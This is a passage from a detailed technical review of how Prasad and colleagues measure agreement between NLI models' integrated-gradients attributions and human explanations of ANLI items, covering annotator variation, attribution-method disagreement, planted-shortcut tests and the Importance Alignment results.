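**The expert measure** relies on people instead. Three of the paper's authors read the passage, hypothesis, label and explanation of 60 items, 20 from each round of ANLI. They marked the words that, in their view, the original writer had thought important for the model's prediction. A word's score is the share of the three who marked it:

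$$I^E(x_i) = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{k=1}^{3} \text{expert}_k(x_i)$$

Here $\text{expert}_k(x_i)$ is 1 if expert $k$ marked the word and 0 otherwise. If two of the three experts marked "only" in the Schulte hypothesis, it would score 0.67. The experts can also see that "one of the first" matters although the writer never repeated it. But their marks are guesses about what someone else thought about a model, and three NLI researchers may well read more into a short explanation than its writer meant.

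### Why not ask for the scores directly?

Prasad and colleagues give two reasons for using written explanations instead of asking annotators which words they expect the model to rely on. Collections of explanations already existed, and more were on the way. They also think most people find it easier and more natural to explain something in words than to predict which word, if blanked out, would change the model's answer most. Ideally, they write, annotators would understand integrated gradients and predict its scores, but this is too hard for most non-experts.

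The second reason is plausible, but it only shows that explanations are easier to collect, not that they contain the word-by-word expectations the method requires. Ordinary annotators can mark words, as e-SNLI's workers did, although those workers marked reasons for a label rather than predictions about a model. Somebody would have to ask people the direct question to find out how badly they answer it.

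### How well the three measures agree

If all three measures captured the same expectations, they would rank the words of an input in a similar order. Prasad and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Hard and expert | 0.24 |
| Soft and expert | 0.14 |
| Hard and soft | 0.11 |

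All three values are reliably above zero, but they are low. The researchers call 0.24 "moderately correlated", which seems generous, because at that level one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other ($0.24^2 \approx 0.06$). Some of the disagreement arises because the hard measure has two possible values and the expert measure has four, so their rankings can rarely match perfectly. This cannot explain why the soft measure, which is continuous, correlates even less with the expert measure.

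Prasad and colleagues accept that neither automatic measure is a perfect substitute for the experts, but argue that their conclusions are safe because the main results hold under all three. This is a reasonable defence when comparing models, since errors about single words may average out over many items. It helps little in detecting a shortcut in one decision, where the scores of single words have to be right. On the Schulte item, the hard measure scores the most important words incorrectly.

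### How much explanations vary between people

The three measures give different results even though they start from the same explanation. Another person might also have explained the item differently. ANLI has only one explanation for each item, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that several could be equally valid.

In *LITEX*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this variation in e-SNLI by sorting explanations into eight kinds of reasoning. Six use only the text, for instance by comparing the meanings of words or pointing out that the premise does not mention something. The other two use knowledge of the world. Of 1,002 pairs with three explanations of the same label, 613 (61.2%) had explanations of more than one kind. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral.

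One trained annotator sorted the explanations. A second person sorted a separate sample of 201 and agreed closely with the first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.862, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Hong and colleagues also split long explanations into parts, so one person's explanation could count as two kinds of reasoning. This added only 102 parts. Even if each had put a different pair into the varied group, over half of the pairs would still belong there without the splitting.

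One of the pairs shows how this affects word scores. The premise is "A man in an Alaska sweatshirt stands behind a counter", and the hypothesis is "The man is wearing a tank top". One annotator explained the contradiction by saying that the man can't be wearing a sweatshirt and a tank top at once. Another said that people in Alaska rarely wear tank tops because it is cold. The hard measure would give "sweatshirt" a 1 and "Alaska" a 0 for the first explanation, and the reverse for the second. The choice of annotator would then determine whether a model that relied on "Alaska" went against human expectations.

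The Alaska explanation is also poor, since a sweatshirt with "Alaska" on it doesn't show where the man is. People can rely on loose associations too, and a method that treats their explanations as the truth will reproduce those associations.

Asking annotators to highlight words would not solve the problem. Both annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", so the highlights don't show how their reasoning differed. Hong and colleagues also found people highlighting different words for essentially the same reason.

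The e-SNLI annotators had to justify labels that were already assigned. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same categories to two datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI, in which annotators chose the label themselves and then explained it. Both datasets use pairs from MultiNLI. In each, the researchers compared four annotators who had labelled many of the same pairs.

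| | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs on which all four chose the same label | 44% | 22% |
| Same kind of reasoning, when all four chose the same label | 76% | 62% |
| Same kind of reasoning, when the four used three different labels | 50% | 54% |

The last two rows show how often any two of the four annotators used the same kind of reasoning. On LiveNLI, this was only slightly more common when all four agreed on the label than when their labels split 2-1-1. People can also give the same reason for different labels. Given a premise about a woman preparing dinner and the hypothesis that she is making dessert, two annotators pointed out that the premise does not mention dessert, but one labeled the pair neutral and the other labeled it a contradiction.

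Part of the variation comes from personal habit. One LiveNLI annotator drew on norms and typical causes in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. A researcher who collects only one explanation per item can't tell a widely shared expectation from one writer's habit.

These percentages are based on categories of reasoning, not words, so they don't directly estimate how often two people would produce the same word scores. Hong and colleagues also measured how many words the explanations share, which is closer to what the hard measure uses. When all four annotators agreed on the label, pairs of explanations averaged 35 out of 100 for shared words on VariErr and 40 on LiveNLI. ANLI's writers could differ even more, because they also had to guess why a model had failed.

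### Whether a model can use the words people mark

A person may also leave out something that a model needs. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested this by giving models only the words that people had marked. In one item from a fact-checking dataset, the claim is that the album "No Way Out" came out in 1997. The annotator marked the evidence for the release date but not the album's title, probably because the passage's subject was obvious. Without the title, the model's support for its original answer fell sharply.

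Carton and colleagues measure this with *sufficiency*. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to the full text $x$, and $r$ is the text reduced to the marked words, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)\bigr)$$

If a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 when it sees the full text and 0.70 when it sees only the marked words, the sufficiency is 0.75. The "No Way Out" item scored 0.005.

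On e-SNLI, the average for RoBERTa was 0.77, and its accuracy fell significantly when it saw only the highlighted words. More accurate models did not make better use of human rationales. On five of the study's six datasets, sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for the simpler logistic regression and random forest models.

Carton and colleagues point out that sufficiency can be low because people missed useful information, or because the model uses the information badly, perhaps having learned a spurious association. Their example of the second problem is an e-SNLI pair in which a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked only "sits" and "laying", which is enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not learned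 the rule people would expect.

When they instead removed only "sits" and "laying" from the same pair, the model's probability for its answer dropped by 0.999. The model evidently depended on the two words the annotator marked, but it also needed the rest of the sentences. Someone who looked only at the sufficiency score would have concluded that the model and the annotator disagreed about what mattered.

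The model may also have done badly because it had not been trained on texts cut down to a few words. To test this, Carton and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa on the human rationales alone. On e-SNLI, the new model was significantly more accurate on rationales than the model trained on full texts, and even more accurate than that model was on full texts. This suggests that the highlighted words contain most of what a model needs if it is trained on them.

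But the highlights may also reveal the label. Workers highlighted close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs and only 16% in neutral ones, so a model trained on highlights could learn to guess the label partly from how many words are left. Carton and colleagues think this difference probably contributed to e-SNLI's unusual result.

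## Measuring which words the model relied on

Prasad and colleagues compare expected importance with *model importance*, a score for how much each word influenced the model. An NLI model outputs only a probability for each label, so an attribution method has to divide one of these probabilities among the input words.

They use *integrated gradients*, as they did for the soft measure. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method for all kinds of neural networks.

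### Integrated gradients

The simplest way to score an input is to change it slightly and see how much the output changes. This rate of change is the *gradient*. It can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. The same can happen when a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99. A slight change to "not" may hardly affect that probability, even if the model would answer differently without the word.

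Integrated gradients deals with this by comparing the input with a *baseline*, an input that represents the absence of information. For photographs, this could be a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of the $i$-th part of the input is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

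Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance this part of the input has moved from the baseline.

Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 2)$:

1. The points on the line are $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$.
2. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is $2\alpha$ on the line and averages 1. Since $x_1$ moved by 1, its score is $1 \times 1 = 1$.
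3. The gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which is $\alpha$ on the line and averages ½. Since $x_2$ moved by 2, its score is $2 \times ½ = 1$.

The scores sum to 2, which is also the change in output, $f(1, 2) - f(0, 0)$. This always holds for integrated gradients, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the property *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. If $x_1$ changes first and $x_2$ afterwards, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 2, because changing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is still zero. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with the same role and the same values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still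 depends on assumptions. The scores also depend on the baseline. Starting from $(1, 0)$, where the output is also 0, the scores for the same input are 0 and 2.

The scores also don't show how inputs work together. Between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, both $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2/2$ give scores of 1 and 1, although neither input has any effect without the other in the first function and each contributes separately in the second. This matters for NLI, where a model should compare words across the two texts. A model that compares "only" with "one of the first" in the Schulte item could get the same word scores as a model that treats each phrase as a separate cue. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

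### Applying it to an NLI model

Language models represent each word, or piece of a word, as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. Integrated gradients gives each number a score, and the word's score is their sum. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is all zeros. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an all-zero embedding can reasonably represent an unimportant word. They approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps and advise developers to check that the scores add up to roughly the right total.

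Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.30 on the baseline and 0.95 on the bamboo-stick pair. The word scores must then sum to 0.65. "Not" might get 0.50, "selling" 0.20, "woman" −0.05 and every other word 0. These scores would mean that "not" and "selling" raised the probability of contradiction and "woman" lowered it.

Prasad and colleagues study items the model got wrong, but they compute the scores for the correct label. For the Schulte item, the scores are therefore for contradiction, although the model answered neutral. A word that moved the model from entailment to neutral without changing the probability of contradiction would score zero, even though it helped cause the wrong answer.

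They then take absolute values, as in the soft measure, so −0.05 becomes 0.05. They write that positive scores would ideally match the reasons for the label and negative scores would match the reasons for the error, but ANLI's explanations mix the two kinds of reasons.

This makes the scores harder to interpret. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives a score's size and sign their meaning, and taking absolute values loses this property. In the bamboo example, the absolute values sum to 0.75, not 0.65.

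Losing the direction is a bigger problem for finding shortcuts. A writer might explain that "only" makes the Schulte hypothesis a contradiction, while in the model "only" lowers the probability of contradiction. Taking absolute values would count this as agreement, even though the word has the opposite effect from what the writer expected. The negative scores would also have been a good place to look for shortcuts, since something led the model away from the right label on these items.

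### How far the methods disagree

Prasad and colleagues chose integrated gradients because it satisfies axioms such as completeness, and because other researchers had questioned the main alternatives. They add that any method that faithfully scores each word could replace it. There are four common alternatives:

- *Attention weights* are numbers that many language models compute internally to decide how much of each word's representation to pass on. They are easy to read off, but information from different words mixes as it moves through the model, so a weight deep inside it may no longer belong to one word.
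- *Occlusion* removes or masks one word at a time and measures how much the output changes.
- *LIME* masks random sets of words in many copies of the input and records the model's outputs. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as word scores.
- *SHAP* is based on adding the words one at a time and averaging each word's contribution over every possible order. A text of 20 words has more than two quintillion orders, so SHAP relies on approximations.

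These methods can disagree even when we know the function exactly. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 2)$, SHAP's averaging over orders and integrated gradients both give 1 and 1, but occlusion gives 2 and 2, because removing either input takes the output to zero. For the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients gives 1 and 0, averaging over orders gives ½ and ½, and occlusion gives 1 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function to compare their method with averaging over orders, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Methods that disagree may be measuring different things, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one has failed.

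In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in practice by comparing attention with five other methods on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For each pair of methods, they computed Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the two methods rank an input's words identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

For the recurrent network, integrated gradients and LIME agreed much less on pairs of sentences than on film reviews. Their correlation was 0.65 and 0.50 on two sets of reviews, but 0.33 on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI and 0.27 on those in SNLI. For DistilBERT, it was low on all four datasets, at 0.11 and 0.29 on the reviews, 0.18 on MultiNLI and 0.15 on SNLI. A correlation of 0.15 means that the two methods put about 58% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Even two versions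 of SHAP had a correlation of only 0.09 on SNLI.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem a little, because $\tau$ also depends on the order of words that hardly matter. In one review, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01. Neely and colleagues also point out that sentence pairs are especially hard to judge, because when two words contradict each other, it isn't clear which should rank higher.

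They suggest that researchers try several attribution methods and have people check whether the results fit human intuition. That may be sensible for other purposes, but it would undermine the search for shortcuts, because the method that agrees best with people is the one least likely to reveal a mismatch.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use translations instead of intuition to test whether attribution methods are faithful. If a multilingual NLI model handles an English sentence pair and its German translation in the same way, a faithful method should give matching words similar scores. They trained models on MultiNLI, scored the words in each language, and correlated the English scores with those for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. When one word matched several, they added the scores, so "20" and "Uhr" together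 were compared with "8pm". Separately, they tested how well each method picked out the words people highlighted in e-SNLI.

Some methods give a separate score for each number in a word's embedding, which researchers can combine into one score per word by taking the mean or the $L_2$ norm. With the mean, positive and negative scores cancel out, so +3 and −3 become 0. The $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, gives about 4.2 for the same pair.

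| Method | Correlation across languages | Match with human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, length | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.41 |

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at the real input by that input, without following a path from a baseline. For both gradient methods in the table, changing the last step of arithmetic affected the results more than switching methods did.

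Consistency across languages is a weak test of faithfulness. One of the methods Zaman and Belinkov tried, layer activation, only records how strongly one layer responds to each word and ignores which label the model chose, yet it reached 0.70, the second-best result. A method can evidently pass this test by consistently giving high scores to the same sort of word, whatever the reason for the model's decision. Different methods were best for faithfulness and plausibility, but the most consistent method was only 0.002 behind the best at matching human highlights.

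### Tests with planted shortcuts

A better test needs a model whose reasons are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create such models by adding a shortcut to the training data. They used two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments, and planted three kinds of cue made from new, meaningless tokens:

- **Single token:** one token gives away the label.
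- **Token in context:** the token gives away the label only if a second token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens are always present, and their order gives away the label.

The planted examples made each dataset 20% larger. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, Bastings and colleagues tested it on examples whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Any faithful ranking should therefore put the planted tokens at the top. The table shows the range of *precision* across the three datasets. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token when the shortcut was a single token and the top two otherwise.

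| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Recurrent network, gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
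| Recurrent network, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |

The LIME figures use 3,000 masked copies. The mask baseline replaces words with the token BERT uses for hidden words. The integrated gradients figures use the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities.

On BERT, integrated gradients with the recommended zero baseline often missed even the easiest cue. On one of the film-review datasets, it ranked the planted token first only 29% of the time, and going from 100 to 1,000 steps barely helped. The plain length of the gradient was nearly perfect on BERT, even though it has the levelling-off problem that integrated gradients is meant to solve. On the recurrent network, however, it found only about half the tokens of the two-token cues. Satisfying axioms is therefore not enough to show that a method will find the words a model uses.

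This is a serious problem for the comparison with human expectations. Six of the eight models that Prasad and colleagues scored are BERT or close relatives of it. If integrated gradients gives a shortcut word too low a score in such a model, the comparison may miss a real mismatch, and if it gives some other word too high a score instead, the comparison may show a false one.

Bastings and colleagues report results from a single training run, and the tokens they planted are simpler than most natural cues. They also tested only cues made of particular words, because a person could hardly recognise a more abstract rule from highlighted words. The overlap heuristics in HANS are abstract rules of this sort. If a model answers entailment because the hypothesis repeats the premise, the influential words may be the same ones a careful reader would use.

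Their test measures how often a method finds a cue that the model uses, but not how often it points to a cue that the model ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both on images. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They also trained normal models that did not rely on these signals. They then scored each attribution map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the added signal. Two unrelated images score close to 0.

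For images with a tag, the integrated gradients maps scored as follows:

| Images | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog photographs, the maps look nearly the same whether or not the model depends on the tag. Nobody expects a tag to indicate a dog's breed, so a comparison with human expectations would flag both models. The warning would be false for the model that doesn't depend on the tag, and false alarms like this make a mismatch weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even in models that relied on it.

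Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who saw attribution maps gave a model that relied on a planted signal a median rating of 3, whether or not they knew about possible signals. The only group that clearly rejected such a model, with a median rating of 2, knew about the possible signals and used a different technique, which tests whether a model responds to a concept chosen in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect spurious cues that nobody has identified beforehand.

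### Large generative models

Attribution is harder for models that write text, because each new word depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested several attribution methods on the openly available models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their tests randomly blank out words, with probabilities based on the attribution scores, and measure how much the model's output changes. The output should stay the same when the important words are kept and change when they are removed.

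Huang and Chan first found a flaw in an earlier version of this test. Methods whose scores were higher on average kept more words, which made them look more faithful. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients about 18, and the random scores preserved Llama's output better (0.132 against 0.089). Huang and Chan corrected this by adjusting the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words.

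With the correction, integrated gradients did better than random scores at finding words that preserve the output, averaging 0.50 against 0.43 on one model and 0.46 against 0.37 on the other. In the test that removed words, it did no better than random scores on one of the models, where both averaged 0.499. In general, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the models need a lot of context or the methods rank the most important words wrongly. A comparison with human expectations depends on the methods ranking those words correctly, since people usually mention only a few words.

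*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the words a model has already generated, which matters for models that write out their reasoning. On two question-answering datasets, this improved faithfulness scores for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by 11% on average and scored higher than standard attribution in all 40 comparisons. But a relative improvement doesn't show that the attributions are accurate enough to identify a shortcut, and the study's tests again rely on altering the input.

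*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the common methods have a more basic problem. It says a faithful attribution must predict what happens when the input changes, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Gradients fail the first requirement because they describe tiny changes to an embedding, while people want to know what would happen if a word were removed. Masking words fails the second if the model wasn't trained on text with gaps. The paper proposes training models on masked text from the start, which doesn't help with a model that already exists.

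Integrated gradients also requires access to a model's internal values, so outside researchers can use it only if the developer has released the model itself. For a model available only as an online service, they have to use methods such as occlusion and LIME, which need only the model's outputs.

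## Scoring the match: Importance Alignment and what it found

Each word of an input now has two scores, its expected importance and its model importance. Prasad and colleagues use a measure called *Importance Alignment* to score how well the two sets agree. It is the correlation between them, corrected for how well the model's scores would have matched an explanation of an unrelated item.

### Building the score

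The calculation has five steps:

1. For one item, compute Pearson's correlation $r$ between model importance and expected importance. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together in a straight line, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls as the other rises.
2. Apply the Fisher transform, $\operatorname{arctanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1+r}{1-r}$.
3. Pick an explanation of a different item at random, score the same input with it, and repeat steps 1 and 2.
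4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2, and average these differences over all items.
5. Convert the average back to the scale of correlations with the inverse function, $\tanh$.

Write $I_m$ for the model importance of an item's words, $I^O_e$ for the expected importance derived from the item's own explanation, and $I^O_{e_R}$ for the one derived from the random explanation. For a dataset $D$, the score is then

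$$\Delta\mathcal{A} = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \Bigl[\operatorname{arctanh}\, r(I_m, I^O_e) - \operatorname{arctanh}\, r(I_m, I^O_{e_R})\Bigr]\right)$$

Correlations cannot go above 1, so high values bunch up below that limit, and the Fisher transform spreads them out. Prasad and colleagues used it because their significance tests assume roughly normally distributed values, and they checked the transformed values by eye.

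Here is the calculation for an invented input of six words:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model importance | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Matched explanation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated explanation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matched explanation marks the two words that influenced the model most, so $r$ is about 0.96, or 2.01 after the transform. The unrelated explanation also marks word 1, perhaps because it is a common word like "people". Its correlation is about 0.44, or 0.47 after the transform. The difference is 1.54, which converts back to 0.91.

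That is much higher than the plain difference of 0.53 between the correlations, because the transform stretches values near 1 so much. The transform makes little difference with weaker correlations, so 0.40 and 0.10 would give a score of 0.31 instead of 0.30.

### What the random explanation removes

Prasad and colleagues wanted to rule out two patterns that could produce a correlation even if the model did not use the words people expected. Words at certain positions, such as the start of the text, might always get high attribution scores. Or certain words might get high scores in any context and also appear often in explanations. Both patterns should raise the correlation with an unrelated explanation about as much as with the matched one, so the subtraction cancels them.

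In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) showed that such patterns do occur. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no token or position carried any information about the label. Over ten training runs, all six attribution methods they tried still favoured particular positions in ways that chance could not explain. On sequences of commas and full stops, integrated gradients treated positions in ModernBERT fairly evenly but favoured full stops over commas. These biases also differed between the two models. Without a correction, a comparison of BERT with RoBERTa might therefore partly reflect such biases.

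The correction leaves another problem, because ANLI's writers often repeat most of the hypothesis in their explanations, as in the Schulte item. If a model's attribution scores are generally higher for the hypothesis than for the long passage, they will correlate with the matched explanation regardless of how the model used the words. They won't correlate in the same way with an unrelated explanation, such as the one about the novelist's brother, which shares no content words with the Schulte hypothesis. A stricter control would mark random words from the same hypothesis, to test whether the model relied on the particular words people mentioned.

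(If an explanation shares no content word with the entire input, the hard measure gives every word a 0 and the correlation is undefined. This must happen often with unrelated explanations, so the result may depend on whether such items are dropped or given a value.)

Pearson's correlation is also sensitive to a single extreme score. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found that in recent language models the highest attribution scores often go to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. No explanation would mention such a token. If the input in the example also had one, with an importance of 2.0, the Importance Alignment would fall from 0.91 to 0.10, even though the other six scores would be unchanged and the model would still rank words 1 and 4 above the other words. The subtraction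 does not correct for this, because the extra token lowers both correlations and shrinks the difference between them.

Using ranks instead of scores would reduce this effect, lowering the result in the same example from 0.59 to 0.27. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared the words that influenced models' answers with the words that influenced their explanations, and found rank correlation a more reliable signal than cosine similarity. Pearson's correlation is the cosine similarity of two lists after subtracting each list's mean, so this finding probably applies here too.

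### The experiment

Prasad and colleagues scored eight models. Six are pretrained transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The other two, a recurrent network and a bag-of-words model, use BERT's word embeddings. The researchers trained all eight on SNLI, MultiNLI, all three rounds of ANLI, and an NLI version of the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

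They tested the models on ANLI's development set but scored only the items each model got wrong. Explanations exist only for items that fooled the original model, and the researchers wanted to compare those failures with the tested models' failures. The models' accuracies ranged from 36% to 58%, which left about 1,300 to 2,100 of the 3,200 items to score for each model.

Different models fail on different items, so a model might score higher just because its failures are easier to explain. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 60 items the experts had marked, all of which every model got wrong. The hard and soft scores were nearly the same as before. The table gives the results for these 60 items, along with each model's accuracy on the full development set.

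| Model | Hard score | Soft score | Expert score | ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 48.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 50.5% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 52.3% |
| BERT-large | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 55.4% |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 58.1% |
| Recurrent network | 0.14 | −0.003 | 0.29 | 40.0% |
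| Bag of words | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 35.8% |

BERT-base has the highest value on all three scores. On the expert score, every model except the bag-of-words model is significantly above zero, so their attribution scores tend to be higher for the words the experts marked. But the tendency is not strong. Even if BERT-base's correlation with unrelated explanations were zero, a correlation of 0.39 would account for only about 15% of the variation in the experts' marks.

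The soft scores are too low to add much. None of the large transformers scores significantly above zero. The paper marks the recurrent network's −0.003 as significantly greater than zero, which cannot be right for a negative average.

The hard measure, which is based on word overlap with the writers' explanations, had a correlation of only 0.24 with the experts' marks. Prasad and colleagues report comparable results with Pearson's correlation. Five of the eight models have expert scores above 0.24. These scores are not strictly comparable with that correlation, because they subtract the random correlation, but BERT-base's attribution scores appear to predict the experts' marks better than the hard measure does. The noise in the hard measure may therefore be larger than the differences between models that it is supposed to detect.

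### Larger models scored lower

In all three families, the base version had a higher expert score than the large version, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.23. Prasad and colleagues tested this difference with a regression that predicts each item's result in step 4 from the model's size and family, and lets both the average result and the effect of size vary by item. The base versions scored significantly higher on all three measures.

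Small models do not always score well. The recurrent network and the bag-of-words model both scored significantly below BERT-base, but the recurrent network scored higher on the expert score (0.29) than all three large transformers.

The regression shows that the difference would probably hold up on other ANLI items, but it provides little evidence about other families of models. With only three families, all three differences would point the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

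It is also unclear whether size affects the models' decisions or only the measurement. Integrated gradients already missed many planted shortcuts in BERT-base-sized models, and it might be less accurate still for the large versions, which have twice as many layers. A large model would also score lower if its attribution scores were concentrated on one or two unmentioned tokens, as in the example with the structural token. The large models might also rely on good evidence that the writers did not mention.

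It seems unlikely that ANLI's writers were describing the particular models they worked against, which were large BERT and large RoBERTa models. If they had been, the large versions should have matched their explanations best, but both scored below their base versions.

### Alignment and accuracy

The large transformers are also more accurate on ANLI than their base versions, so Prasad and colleagues asked whether alignment falls as accuracy rises. They computed alignment and accuracy for each seed and each round, and correlated the two across all models.

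The correlation between accuracy and the expert score was 0.42, which would mean that more accurate models are better aligned. But it came entirely from the bag-of-words model, which is low on both. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04, and those for the hard and soft scores were −0.09 and 0.04. Prasad and colleagues conclude that accuracy and alignment are "orthogonal dimensions" on which to evaluate models. (They found no significant overall correlation with accuracy on HANS either.)

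This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Across all the items that models got wrong, not just the 60, the hard score had a statistically significant correlation of 0.39 with accuracy. The paper's appendix doesn't report this correlation without the bag-of-words model, so it may or may not have the same cause as the 0.42.

A lack of correlation is also hard to establish with so few models. The five seeds of BERT-base are nearly the same model. If we count each model once and leave out the bag-of-words model, seven remain, and a correlation among seven independent points has to reach about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level.

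The averages in the table suggest a negative relation between alignment and accuracy. Among the six transformers, accuracy has a correlation of −0.83 with the expert score and −0.77 with the hard score. Six models are very few, and this is largely the size effect again, since the large versions are more accurate. But the result also depends heavily on what goes into the calculation. Combining the three rounds could have hidden a negative relation between models, for example if all of them were more accurate and better aligned on the easier first round.

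The correlation between alignment and accuracy can therefore be positive, near zero or negative, depending on the choice of models and items, so it isn't evidence that the two are independent. The results do support the weaker claim that high accuracy doesn't guarantee high alignment. ELECTRA-large was ten percentage points more accurate than BERT-base, but its expert score was about half as high.

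### How ERASER measures agreement

Most research on this kind of agreement uses simpler scores from ERASER, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. One of the seven is e-SNLI. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, propose scores for two situations. If a method selects a definite set of words $S$ and people marked the set $A$, two scores apply:

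- **Token F1** combines precision $P$, the share of selected words that people marked, with recall $R$, the share of marked words that the method selected: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.
- **The overlap ratio** is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, $|S \cap A| / |S \cup A|$. ERASER treats a ratio above 0.5 as a match and then calculates an F1 score from the matches.

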